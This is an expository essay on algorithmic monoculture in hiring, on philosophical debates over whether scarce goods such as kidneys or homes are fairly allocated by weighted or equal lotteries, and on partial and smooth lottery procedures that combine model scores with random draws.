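Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that figures like these exaggerate the harm, because a person can receive several offers but take only one job. They use "monoculture" to mean a field in which everyone decides with the same algorithm. In the example, the 25 successful people hold three offers each. If each employer has 25 jobs to fill, 50 jobs are still empty after those people choose, so the employers go further down the list. With 75 jobs and 100 applicants, 25 people end up without work whether the employers use the same algorithm or hold lotteries.

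Whether employers share a model can change who those 25 are. Under a shared ranking, they are the bottom 25. With separate models, a person can miss out even if every model ranks her second, because each employer hires its own favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that it is unclear which arrangement is more likely to shut out a whole group, such as a racial group. If every available model were extremely biased against some group, sharing one would be worse. If none were, a shared model could not leave a whole group at the bottom, but separate models could still shut one out by accident.

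They also consider whether a shared model would leave the same people unemployed year after year. They argue that a good model would respond to recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking would change. Under separate models, the same person can miss out even after every ranking reverses. With three candidates and two jobs, one employer might rank them A, B, C and the other C, B, A. Then A and C get the jobs, and B still misses out if both employers reverse their rankings.

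The argument depends on employers refilling every vacancy and on everyone applying everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real employers advertise at different times and that people apply to only some of them. The argument also works less well for interviews, since one person can attend several, and an employer with a full shortlist has no empty place to offer.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss an unpublished manuscript in which Creel argues that an applicant whom the software always screens out never gets a chance at human consideration. On her view, these applicants could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative excluded fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though it may give her confidence and practice. They add that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning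 the championship when the season began. The comparison fits less well for an applicant whose score barely changes between employers, because each new application gives her little chance of a different result.

### Evidence from real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All of the employers used the same supplier, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games and scores them with models trained on each employer's existing staff. About 42% of applications were not recommended by the software, and the researchers treat this as a rejection because employers rarely considered those applicants further.

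Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If four independent screeners each refused 42% of applicants, the average rate, all four would refuse the same person only about 3% of the time. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% if ten independent screeners each refused applicants at the average rate. The researchers also found significantly more exclusion than independence would produce when they used the actual refusal rate for each position.

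Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice. The correlation came mostly from different models using the same records, since pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But a person would have to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being refused by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

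As a comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The companies' refusals were consistent with independent decisions. But the economists had designed the applicants to be about equally attractive, so the companies had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ in quality, so employers who judged them well would tend to refuse the same weak ones even if they decided independently.

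The size of the effect therefore depends on what one expects independent employers to do. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost vanish when the analyst changes the baseline, or the set of models and cases studied. Bommasani and colleagues found that rejections by one supplier's models are concentrated on the same people, which is the harm Creel and Hellman describe. Because Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict good work, their data don't show how many of those people the models misjudged.

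### Adding randomness or using more varied models

Creel and Hellman would welcome a law against one company's algorithms dominating a whole sector, but they expect it to fall short where suppliers share data. They recommend introducing randomness. Because of predictive multiplicity, an employer often has several models to choose from, so it could keep all those above a certain accuracy and pick one at random for each decision.

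Suppose one model wrongly rejects a strong candidate called Alice and another, equally accurate, wrongly rejects Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice is refused everywhere. If three employers each pick between the two at random, her chance of being rejected by all three is 1 in 8, and so is Juan's. Employers lose little because the models are about equally good. Creel and Hellman also point out that each successful candidate is still chosen for a reason, since one of the models rated her among the best.

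The alternative to a random draw is for employers to use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety this would bring. The study had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none.

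That is far below the 75% that a single shared model would exclude. Some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuited to the job, since every employer was hiring for the same one. But Kim and colleagues also found that the models' errors were correlated. On two larger sets of exam questions, the more accurate models tended to share more wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, employers who each buy the best system available may get less variety than they would expect from the number of suppliers.

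Hedden and Raghavan suggest pooling the models. In their simulations, each employer saw an applicant's true quality with some random error. Employers who all used the average of their separate estimates made the best hires. Those who relied on their own estimates did almost as well, and those who shared a single estimate did worse. Pooling may be impractical, because rival firms would have to combine their data and judgements. It also produces one list, so applicants get no second opinion.

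Using different models does not help a person whom all of them misjudge. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. If a model overlooks Alice only under some random seeds, retraining it with new seeds can produce models that recognise her. They prove that, for training methods with a certain kind of stability, the chance that every model is wrong about her shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

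Retraining a model with new random seeds does not help a rejected person if the data contain nobody like her. Suppose she belongs to a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including no one from the group, and every model trained on that sample may then reject her. With 5,000 cases the chance falls to 0.7%, so the remedy is more data. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that equally accurate models often fail to spread opportunities more widely, partly because structural biases lead all of them to treat some qualified people as risky.

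Drawing at random among such models would not help these people either, because every model in the draw would refuse them. An equal lottery would give them a chance, but only because it ignores all the scores, including the accurate ones.

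## The arguments for and against allocating by lottery

An equal lottery gives every eligible family a chance of a home, including those a model would misjudge. Whether that makes it fair depends on what a chance is worth to people who get nothing else, and on whether people with strong claims should have only the same chance as people with weaker ones. Philosophers usually argue about this with medical examples, such as a hospital with one kidney and two patients who will die without it.

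### Broome's theory of fairness

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticised John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, the theory that the right choice is the one with the greatest total benefit. Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from a few assumptions, including that a society should compare uncertain options by their expected value, as a rational individual would. Suppose a hospital has one kidney to give to either Ann or Bryant, and saving either of them is worth 10. Tossing a fair coin is then worth (½ × 10) + (½ × 10) = 10. A coin that favours Ann nine times out of ten is also worth 10, as is giving her the kidney outright. On Harsanyi's assumptions, the hospital therefore has no reason to prefer the fair coin to giving Ann the kidney. Diamond objected that this conflicts with what people feel about justice, because the coin toss is fair and the gift to Ann is not.

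John Broome (1984) argued in *Selecting people randomly* that a utilitarian approach cannot adequately explain why the coin toss is fair. He developed his own account in a 1990 article, "Fairness". It starts from claims, which are duties owed to the person who would receive the good. A hospital might have a reason to treat a surgeon first because she will go on to save others, but that reason is not a duty owed to her, so it gives her no claim. Her need for treatment may give her a claim, as may a right or a debt of gratitude.

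Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that claims should be satisfied, and that they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. These are separate requirements, and only the second concerns fairness, which for Broome is about how people fare compared with one another. On this view, if two patients have equal claims and the hospital gives both of them nothing, it has treated them perfectly fairly.

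The fairest thing the hospital could do would therefore be to throw the kidney away. Broome doesn't recommend this, because the good of saving a life outweighs the unfairness of saving only one. In *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998), he similarly holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway.

On Broome's theory, a lottery is less fair than wasting the kidney but fairer than giving it straight to Ann. It treats the patients equally before the draw but not after it, whereas giving the kidney straight to Ann treats them unequally throughout. Piller points out that a lottery is right on this theory only if the benefit of handing out the good is large enough to justify the remaining unfairness. He gives the example of two children who would each rather cancel a family outing than see the other win a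 draw over where to go, a preference that Broome's theory partly supports.

### Unequal claims and weighted lotteries

If the good can be divided, people with unequal claims can get unequal shares. If it cannot, Broome suggests giving them unequal chances. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the rule for a single indivisible good as

chance of person x = S(x) / (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)),

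where S is the strength of a person's claim and n is the number of people with claims. If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bryant's, her chance is 2/3 and his is 1/3. The weighted lottery for the 25 homes applied this rule in each round. Governments have also used cruder versions. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, most citizens had one chance, while orphans, heads of families and veterans of the Revolutionary War had two.

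Broome's main argument for weighting is that small differences should not have huge effects. If two people with equal claims should each have a 50% chance, it is implausible that one of them should have no chance once her claim is very slightly weaker.

Setting the weights requires deciding what people have a claim to. Piller asks whether a young patient has a stronger claim to scarce treatment than an old one. She does if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but not if sick people have a claim only to medical attention. Similarly, the housing office must decide whether claims depend on nights without shelter or years on the waiting list, and its decision may change which family comes first.

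### Whether a chance is worth anything to the loser

A family that loses the draw may say that its chance did it no good. Broome wrote that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", and many readers, including Gerard Vong in 2015 and Henning in *From Choice to Chance?*, have taken him to mean that the chance is a substitute for the good itself. Henning argues that it is a mistake to treat chances as benefits.

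Henning imagines several hungry people and one can of food. Under one procedure, everybody gets a can opener and then one person gets the can. Under another, the winner gets the can and an opener together. Anyone in the first procedure should want an opener, since she will need it if she wins the can. But it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that having an opener made them better off. Henning does not claim that chances are exactly like can openers, but he thinks a chance of getting a good is also useful only as a step towards getting it.

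His other test concerns a rescuer who can save only one of two people. The rescuer can toss a fair coin or save the person whose name he wrote on a piece of paper earlier. If you are one of the two and think both names are equally likely to be on the paper, your prospect of survival is 50% either way. Henning sees no reason for you to pay to have the coin tossed. Anyone who adds the value of having a chance to the value of that prospect counts the same thing twice.

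These arguments succeed against the idea that a lottery compensates the people who lose it. Piller replies that Broome's case for lotteries never depended on that idea. On his reading, equal chances matter because giving them is one way of treating people equally, whether or not the chances are worth having. The lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness but leaves the loser's claim to the good unsatisfied.

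This is a good defence of the theory, although Broome's wording gives his critics some support. He wrote that a lottery partly meets the requirement of fairness only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of a person's claim. An office that takes Piller's view can truthfully tell a losing family that it had the same chance as the others, but should not present that chance as a substitute for a home.

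### When a weak claim beats a strong one

Broome's rule gives even a very weak claim some chance. Brad Hooker objected in 2005 that this can be unfair to the person with the stronger claim. He imagined one patient who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the second patient a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Hooker asked how it could be right to risk the first patient's life even at those odds, and thought it completely fair to give her the medicine.

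Jain and colleagues compare two pairs of patients. In each pair, both patients need the same kidney. With the kidney, patients a and b would have survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49, while patients c and d would have chances of 0.99 and 0.01. If every patient would die without the kidney, and the strength of a claim equals the chance of survival with it, a weighted lottery gives patient b a 49% chance of the kidney and patient d a 1% chance.

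If the two patients' chances of survival add up to 1 and the stronger patient's chance is p, a weighted lottery saves an average of p² + (1 − p)² lives per kidney. The table shows the average number of survivors if the hospital makes the same decision 100 times.

| Chances of survival | Kidney goes to the stronger claim | Weighted lottery | Equal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 51 | 50.02 | 50 |
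| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 90 | 82 | 50 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99 | 98.02 | 50 |

The weighted lottery loses 0.98 lives per 100 kidneys in both the first case and the last, but it gives patient b a 49% chance of getting the kidney in the first and patient d only a 1% chance in the last. The lottery therefore loses 49 times as many lives in the last case for each percentage point of chance it gives the weaker patient. If b wins, the kidney goes to someone almost as likely to benefit as a, whereas if d wins, c loses a nearly certain recovery and the kidney will almost certainly be wasted.

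Most people's intuition probably changes somewhere between these cases, and the change should probably be gradual. For every 100 kidneys, each percentage point of chance given to the patient less likely to survive reduces the expected number of survivors by the gap between the two patients' chances of survival, so the loss grows steadily as the gap widens. When those chances are 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted lottery already loses an expected 12.5 lives per 100 kidneys, which is hard to defend.

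Piller tests whether the intuition is more about saving lives than about fairness. He imagines two workers who finish a job early, when only one of them can go home. Both would enjoy the time off equally, but one did nine times as much of the work. A lottery with chances of 90% and 10% could send home the worker who did less, and Piller thinks this would be seriously unfair. If one had done only slightly more than the other, he would be happy to use a weighted lottery.

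He argues that Broome's theory can accept both judgements. Giving the good straight to the stronger claimant is unfair to the weaker one, who loses a chance that matches her claim. A lottery risks the greater unfairness of neglecting the stronger claim. Denying the weaker claimant a chance seems worse at 51% and 49%, but risking neglect of the stronger claim seems worse when the gap is large. Broome wrote that a lottery is appropriate when it is important to be fair and the claims are "equal or roughly equal". Hooker's objection therefore refutes a rule that always requires a weighted lottery, but not Broome's theory.

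Defending the theory this way makes it less definite. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, objects that its supporters offer no detailed criteria for when a difference is small enough, and that they simply assume a patient whose claim is worth 49% must have a 49% chance. If officials can reliably tell which claim is stronger, he sees nothing unfair in satisfying it.

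Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, also rejects the weighing that Broome's theory requires. He argues that fairness in the outcome always comes first, and that any fairness a lottery contributes counts only after that. If giving the kidney to patient a is even slightly fairer as an outcome, the fairness of holding a lottery cannot outweigh that difference.

Broome replies that fairness would then matter implausibly little, because even the smallest difference between two claims would outweigh everything a lottery could add. Piller finds this convincing but admits that it begs the question against someone like Hooker, who denies that a lottery between slightly unequal claims is fair at all. The dispute over 0.51 and 0.49 seems unresolved for cases where the hospital knows those figures are exact.

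Real hospitals and housing offices don't know exactly how strong each person's claim is. A model that scores two patients at 0.51 and 0.49 may easily rank them in the wrong order, and an equally accurate model might reverse them. Jain and colleagues' second argument for lotteries is that the benefit an office seems to give up by randomising may be illusory, because the scores were never precise enough to secure it. This argument doesn't depend on Broome's view of what a slightly weaker claim deserves.

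### Whether anyone can measure a claim

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected in 2015 that nobody can work out the right weights for a weighted lottery. Someone who needs a medicine to save her life clearly has a stronger claim to it than someone who needs it to save an arm, who in turn has a stronger claim than someone who needs it to save a finger. But there seems to be no accurate way to calculate how much more an arm should count than a finger. They argue that fairness cannot require the impossible, so it cannot require correctly weighted lotteries.

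Sharadin replies that the rule needs only the relative strengths of claims. If two patients will both die without the medicine, their chances should be equal, and nobody has to say how strong either claim is in absolute terms. He also points out that the objection would rule out proportional shares of money or food, which hardly anyone rejects. He thinks people who cannot measure claims should approximate the rule, much as people who cannot calculate exact probabilities still try to reason well about evidence.

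This rescues Broome's principle, but an office still has to choose its odds. A model's score doesn't settle them, even though it already runs from 0 to 1, because the same ranking is compatible with many different odds. Suppose two families score 0.4 and 0.8. The weighted lottery gives them chances of 33% and 67%. If the office had recorded need on a scale from 1 to 2, the same families would score 1.4 and 1.8, and their chances would be 44% and 56%. As Piller notes, temperature scales have the same limitation, because it makes no sense to call one day twice as hot as another.

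The calculation objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who says that a particular set of weights is the fair one. It is much less of a problem for an equal lottery among people whose claims the office cannot tell apart, since that lottery needs no weights. Fumagalli uses the objection to favour direct allocation, which needs only the order of the claims and not the size of the differences. That is an advantage when the order is clear, but the office doesn't know the order of families who score 0.75 and 0.76.

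### When reasons run out

Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, defends lotteries as a way of choosing when no good reasons remain for preferring one option. The simplest case is a tie, as when two candidates get the same number of votes. Sometimes a difference exists but finding it would take more effort than it is worth. Sometimes people cannot compare the claims at all, however hard they try. Elster asks how anyone would compare a tax lawyer's usefulness to society with a public defender's, or a general's past contributions with a factory worker's.

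Elster says that in such cases one "might as well" use a lottery, not that one must. But he gives reasons to prefer it to other arbitrary rules, such as choosing the tallest person. Taller people tend to earn more, so that rule would favour people who are already better off. People also waste effort trying to meet any criterion they can influence. A lottery is simple and avoids both problems.

The argument that lotteries save the cost of assessing people has limits. Elster thinks it works best for hiring workers or admitting law students, where the aim is to benefit society. When people have claims based on need, a difference large enough to detect will usually be worth detecting. Fumagalli agrees for life-saving treatment, and notes that doctors relied on medical need and clinical factors to allocate intensive care during the first wave of COVID-19. A housing office can therefore justify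 a lottery once further assessment no longer distinguishes reliably between families, but not merely to avoid assessing them.

Fumagalli adds that failing to find a difference doesn't show that two claims are equal, since officials may have missed something important. He is right, but officials who may have missed something important about two families have no more reason to trust a ranking of them than to treat them as tied. Elster thinks people resist this conclusion because they dislike admitting uncertainty: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." Ranking families by a hundredth of a point may be one of these rituals.

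Incentives can justify a lottery even when there are good reasons to choose some candidates over others. Elster observes that an army could select soldiers by physical ability alone, but a lottery gives young men less reason to injure themselves to avoid service. Lotteries can also discourage useful effort. If an agency awarded research grants at random, its pool of applicants would change, so it could not assume that the proposals would still be as good.

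### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone (2011) argues in *The Luck of the Draw* that a lottery has a "sanitizing effect": because it decides without using any reasons, it prevents bad ones, such as racism or favouritism, from influencing the choice. Since a lottery also excludes good reasons, he holds that it is appropriate only when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

Henning answers that a lottery is not the only way to keep bad reasons out. He adapts an example in which a rescuer picks a random day of the year and saves whichever person has the next birthday. If their birthdays are a week apart, the person with the earlier one will be saved on 358 of the 365 days. The chances are very unequal, but prejudice cannot affect the result. He thinks a rescuer facing two equal claims may simply pick someone. On this view, Stone's argument shows that a choice should be impartial, but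 not that people must have equal chances.

Henning also argues that prejudice may affect who enters the draw. A sexist official will probably judge a woman's claim to be weaker than a man's equal claim, rather than recognise that they are equal and then choose unfairly between them, so the two will never enter a lottery together. Similarly, if a model wrongly scores a family at 0.50, a draw among families scored between 0.70 and 0.80 won't help that family.

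One reply is that a lottery lets everyone see that bad reasons played no part in the selection, an argument Henning associates with the philosopher David Wasserman. Henning denies that a private rescuer has to prove her good motives, but allows that public institutions may have to. He prefers quotas for these institutions. He imagines officials who must save equal numbers of men and women but may otherwise choose as they like, and he thinks this achieves more than a coin toss could.

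A quota, however, protects only the groups it lists. Henning's example assumes a society in which people differ in no important way except sex, but a real housing office deals with families who differ in dozens of ways. An official who can choose freely within a quota can also favour a friend or take a bribe. Elster stresses that random selection removes this power, and with it applicants' reason to bribe or threaten officials. Stone's argument therefore still holds for public bodies, at least for the part of the decision that the draw replaces.

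Writers also disagree about whether the chances must actually be equal. Elster thinks it is enough that people believe the device is unbiased. Henning describes a coin that everybody reasonably believed to be fair until scientists found, after the toss, that the loser had never had a chance. He expects many supporters of lotteries to feel that the loser can complain. A similar mistake happened in the American draft lottery of 1940, when the first 2,400 draws produced no number between 300 and 600 because the organisers had mixed the numbers badly. A man with an unlucky number may have had a complaint even though no official meant him any harm.

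### Whether a lottery lets officials avoid responsibility

Some defenders of lotteries see an advantage in relieving doctors of the burden of choosing who will live. Fumagalli objects that doctors who use a lottery are still responsible for using it, and have to explain why they leave this decision to chance when people normally expect them to decide on the merits. Henning calls the relief "false" because a coin toss has an effect only if someone has decided to act on it.

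The charge that lotteries let officials avoid responsibility is fair against an official who tells a family that the computer made the choice. But officials are still responsible for the rule, each family's chances and the draw. Elster cites Thomas Gataker, whose 1619 book on lots described their use as a deliberate choice to let something without intentions decide. An office can give a reason for that choice by showing that it could not distinguish between the families' claims. If it could have done so but didn't try, it is using the lottery to avoid responsibility.

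An office should also not add chance merely to spare the losers' feelings. Elster imagines a teacher who gives a B to one in ten of the papers that deserve an A, so that students with a B can believe they were unlucky. Some students would insist on their correct grades, since the teacher already knows them. A lottery may make losing easier to bear, but only as a side effect of using it for some other reason.

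### When a lottery is appropriate

Most of these writers could accept a lottery under fairly narrow conditions. The good has to be scarce, since an office with 100 homes and 100 families should house everyone. It also has to be indivisible, which Sharadin points out depends on what the good is for. People can usually split $1,000, but not if they need it for an operation that costs exactly that much. The claims should also be nearly equal, or the office should be unable to tell reliably which is stronger.

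Writers agree more about what an office may do than about what it must do. Henning finds nothing wrong with holding a lottery between equal claims but denies that anyone has a duty to hold one. Fumagalli accepts that officials sometimes cannot separate claims but doubts that a lottery is the only justified way to break a tie. Hooker and Lazenby would resist a lottery where one claim is known to be slightly stronger.

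Most supporters of lotteries still want the strongest claim to win when claims clearly differ. Ben Saunders defends lotteries, but in *The Equality of Lotteries* he considers it appropriate to give organs to the people whose need is greatest or most urgent. Peterson goes further than most in *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, arguing for distributing pandemic vaccine by lottery and criticising governments for giving too much weight to people's usefulness to society. He defends the lottery purely by its consequences, without relying on Broome's idea of fairness.

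Lotteries are unsuitable where people are not competing for anything. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by throwing dice. She treats every student the same way, so she is fair in Broome's comparative sense. But each student can still complain, because an essay should get the mark it deserves, and one student's good mark takes nothing away from another student. Piller would call the marking unjust rather than unfair. According to *To be fair*, several later writers, including Hooker, Saunders and Lazenby, want a theory of fairness that also covers what people deserve regardless of how others fare.

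A criminal verdict resembles the essay mark in that defendants do not compete for acquittals, but far more is at stake. Giving every defendant a 50% chance of acquittal would treat them equally but wrong every innocent person convicted. Elster sees no argument for lotteries in modern criminal law.

Courts have used lotteries in the past. Under an old Frisian law, when nobody knew who had killed a man, the accusers named seven suspects. One draw decided whether any of them was guilty, and if so, a second draw decided which. Elster thinks the Frisians probably believed that God controlled the result, so they saw the draw as a way of finding the truth. Without that belief, the draw only punishes someone at random.

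Swedish and Finnish courts of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries used lots in a case that is harder to dismiss, where several men had attacked the victim and nobody could tell which of them had struck the fatal blow. The court drew lots to decide who should die, probably on the principle that one death called for only one life. This looks more like allocating a scarce good, because the court had fixed the number of executions at one and the men seemed equally guilty, but the scarcity came entirely from the court's own rule. A court that judges each defendant on what he did has no fixed number of punishments to hand out.

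Whether a family qualifies to apply for housing depends on that family alone, and the housing office should decide this correctly for every applicant. Families compete only when more of them qualify than there are homes, and only then can a draw be fair.

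## How to combine a score with a lottery, and what it costs

When more families qualify than there are homes, the office has to decide how much the scores should affect each family's chance of getting one. That choice determines how much a lottery lowers the average score of the families housed. In the example of 100 families with scores from 0.01 to 1.00, a strict ranking gives the 25 homes to families with an average score of 0.88, while an equal lottery lowers the average to about 0.51. This difference overstates the real loss if the scores are unreliable.

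### Chances in proportion to claims

The main procedure of Jain and colleagues is the weighted lottery described earlier. In round t, family i has the chance

wᵢₜ = cᵢ / Cₜ,

where cᵢ is the strength of its claim and Cₜ is the sum of the claims of all families not yet picked.

Jain and colleagues turn Broome's theory of claims into two conditions that must hold in every round:

1. A person with a stronger claim has a higher chance than a person with a weaker one.
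2. Anyone with a claim above zero has a chance above zero.

A strict ranking fails the second condition because everyone below the cut-off has no chance. It also fails the first, since it treats the family at 0.75 the same as the family at 0.10. An equal lottery meets the second condition but fails the first.

These conditions don't determine how much people's chances should differ. An office that squared every score before the draw would also meet both conditions, and its results would be closer to a ranking. The proportional rule follows Broome most directly, but when claims vary widely, its winners have a much lower average score than a ranking would give. In the housing example, about 7 of the 25 homes would go to families in the bottom half of the list, and the winners' average score would be about 0.65.

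### Drawing lots only near the cut-off

Jain and colleagues accept that a weighted lottery over everyone can be unfair when some claims are far stronger than others, so they propose a partial version. With k places to fill, the office gives k − k′ to the people with the strongest claims and fills the other k′ by a draw among the n′ people closest to the cut-off. The two conditions then apply only to the people in the draw.

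Suppose the housing office sets k′ at 10 and n′ at 20. The 15 families with scores of 0.86 or more get homes outright. The 20 families with scores from 0.66 to 0.85 compete for the remaining 10 homes, and the other 65 families get nothing. If the office weights the draw by score, the chances within the group run from about 45% to 54%. With differences that small, it could give all 20 families a 50% chance, as most research funders do in their lotteries. The average score of the 25 families who get homes is then 0.86, only 0.02 lower than under a strict ranking.

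This version assumes that only cases near the cut-off are doubtful. But a model can also be unreliable about a family it scores at 0.95, for example if the training data contained few similar families. Jain and colleagues propose two variants for such cases.

One variant uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. The office trains 11 models, each on a random half of the past records. It accepts everyone whom all 11 models rank in the top k and refuses everyone whom none of them rank there. The rest enter a draw weighted by the share of models that selected them, so someone selected by 8 models has four times the weight of someone selected by 2. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses the original scores as weights instead. This could matter a good deal, because two people with similar scores may be selected by very different numbers of models.

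The other variant flags people who are unlike the training data. The office measures how far each person's record lies from the training records and compares that distance with the distances for a reserved set of past cases. In the main test, this flagged about a fifth of people. The office takes any places that flagged people would have won under the ranking and allocates them by an equal lottery among everyone flagged. Here too the pseudocode uses weights, although the main text specifies an equal draw.

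### The test on Swiss unemployment records

Jain and colleagues tested these procedures on 2003 Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had not received help such as job training. The models predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year, as 44% of these people did. The researchers then assumed an agency had places for 25% of people and measured how many of those selected had stayed unemployed that long.

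A strict ranking selected correctly 63.3% of the time, on average across three kinds of model. When the researchers filled half the places by ranking and drew the other half from the people nearest the cut-off, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points. An equal lottery over everyone would have been right about 44% of the time, so the partial lottery kept nearly all of the accuracy gained by using the models.

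The next table shows the percentage of correct selections when the draw depended on disagreement between retrained models. The last column gives the percentage for a draw near the cut-off with the same number of places and people.

| Model | Strict ranking | Draw where models disagree | Draw near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Random forest | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
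| Decision tree | 62.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 |

When 32% of the places were allocated by lottery, the random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, lost 0.2 points if the draw was based on disagreement and 0.6 points if it was based on closeness to the cut-off. Disagreement was not always the better basis. When there were places for only 10% of people, the decision tree lost 4.9 points with a draw based on disagreement and 1.2 points with one based on closeness to the cut-off.

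The draw among unusual people did worse. It reallocated only 1% to 3% of the places yet lost 0.4 to 0.7 points, against about 0.1 for an equally large draw near the cut-off. Because it spreads so few places over a fifth of the population, each flagged person has a chance of only about 1% to 4%, including people the model ranked near the top, who would otherwise be certain of a place. On a second data set, of American incomes, the loss reached 7.6 points.

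All these figures measure how well the agency would have found people who needed help, not whether training would have got those people back to work.

Jain and colleagues also used a simulation of 1,000 people to estimate how far lotteries would reduce systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker refuses the same person. Each simulated decision-maker could see people's claims only with some error. With at least three decision-makers, the best partial lottery reduced the exclusion rate by more than 20% for a 2% loss in expected benefit. The reduction is limited because a partial lottery does nothing for people ranked too low to enter it. If several employers share one ranking and each fills half its places by lot from the next people in line, as in the Swiss test, the bottom 62.5% are still refused everywhere.

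### How a small change can move the odds

A strict ranking has one cutoff, where a family's chance drops from 100% to zero. The partial lottery in the housing example has two smaller drops, from 100% to 50% between scores of 0.86 and 0.85, and from 50% to zero between 0.66 and 0.65. If the office finds an error in the file of the family at 0.65 and raises its score to 0.665, that family's chance rises from zero to 50%, and the family at 0.66 drops out of the draw.

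The jumps can be much larger when the procedure determines how many people enter the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses such a procedure for research grants. It calculates a range for each proposal that should contain its true quality half of the time, and sets a funding line at the estimated quality of the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and draws lots among the rest.

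*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) shows how unstable this can be. In its example, ten proposals compete for three grants. At first the line lies inside the ranges of the best three and just above the ranges of the other seven, so the best three are certain to win. If the third proposal's estimate falls by a tiny amount, the line falls with it and touches all ten ranges, so every proposal now has a 30% chance. Goldberg and colleagues call a procedure maximally unstable if an arbitrarily small change to one proposal can switch the procedure from a fixed choice to an equal lottery among everyone.

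More money can also reduce a proposal's chances. When the researchers reran the Swiss procedure on 2020 data, some proposals' chance of funding fell from 75% to 52% when the number of grants rose from 89 to 90. An extra grant moves the funding line, which can bring more proposals into the draw.

Their paper contains a more basic objection to using lotteries to deal with uncertainty. A lottery's expected benefit is the average of the expected benefits of all the lists it could produce, so at least one of those lists is as good as the lottery. A funder that trusts its probabilities and cares only about expected benefit can therefore choose that list without a draw. The Swiss procedure is open to this objection because it calculates its ranges from such a model of probabilities.

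Goldberg and colleagues answer that funders usually have no probabilities they can trust. They may know only that one proposal's plausible range overlaps another's. If two overlapping proposals compete for one grant, a funder that picks one may pick the worse of the two, while a funder that tosses a coin has a 50% chance of being right whichever is better. Their method, MERIT, sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximise the expected number of truly best proposals selected in the worst case. It never selects a proposal while rejecting one whose range lies entirely above its own. Protection against the worst case gives a cautious funder a reason to randomise, but a funder that wants only the best average result still lacks one. The fairness arguments for lotteries don't depend on which of these aims the funder has.

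### A lottery without cliffs

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, May 2026) proposes a rule designed to avoid sudden jumps in a candidate's chance of selection. The researchers first measured these jumps using real review scores from two computer science conferences and the Swiss funder. In each data set, they looked for the review where a one-point change would have the largest effect. When there were places for 10% of candidates, that change moved someone's chance by 31 to 47 percentage points under MERIT and by 53 to 92 points under the Swiss procedure. These are worst cases, and the researchers built the ranges more simply than the Swiss funder does, so the results do not show how often the funder's actual decisions depended on one review.

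Under the proposed rule, a candidate's chance rises in a straight line with the score until it reaches 100%:

pᵢ = min(1, max(0, w·uᵢ + b)).

Here uᵢ is the candidate's score, and the office chooses the slope w. It then adjusts b until the candidates' chances add up to the number of places. A steep slope brings the result close to a ranking, and a slope of zero gives an equal lottery.

If the housing office chooses a slope of 5, b is −3.275. The same 15 families get homes outright as in the partial lottery, and the same 20 enter the draw. The family with a score of 0.75 has a 5 × 0.75 − 3.275 = 47.5% chance of getting a home. The table compares four procedures.

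| Family's score | Strict ranking | Weighted lottery over everyone | Partial lottery | Smooth lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | about 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 100% | about 40% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 0.80 | 100% | about 38% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 0.76 | 100% | about 37% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.75 | 0% | about 36% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 0.70 | 0% | about 34% | 50% | 22.5% |
| 0.66 | 0% | about 33% | 50% | 2.5% |
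| 0.60 | 0% | about 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score of winners | 0.88 | about 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

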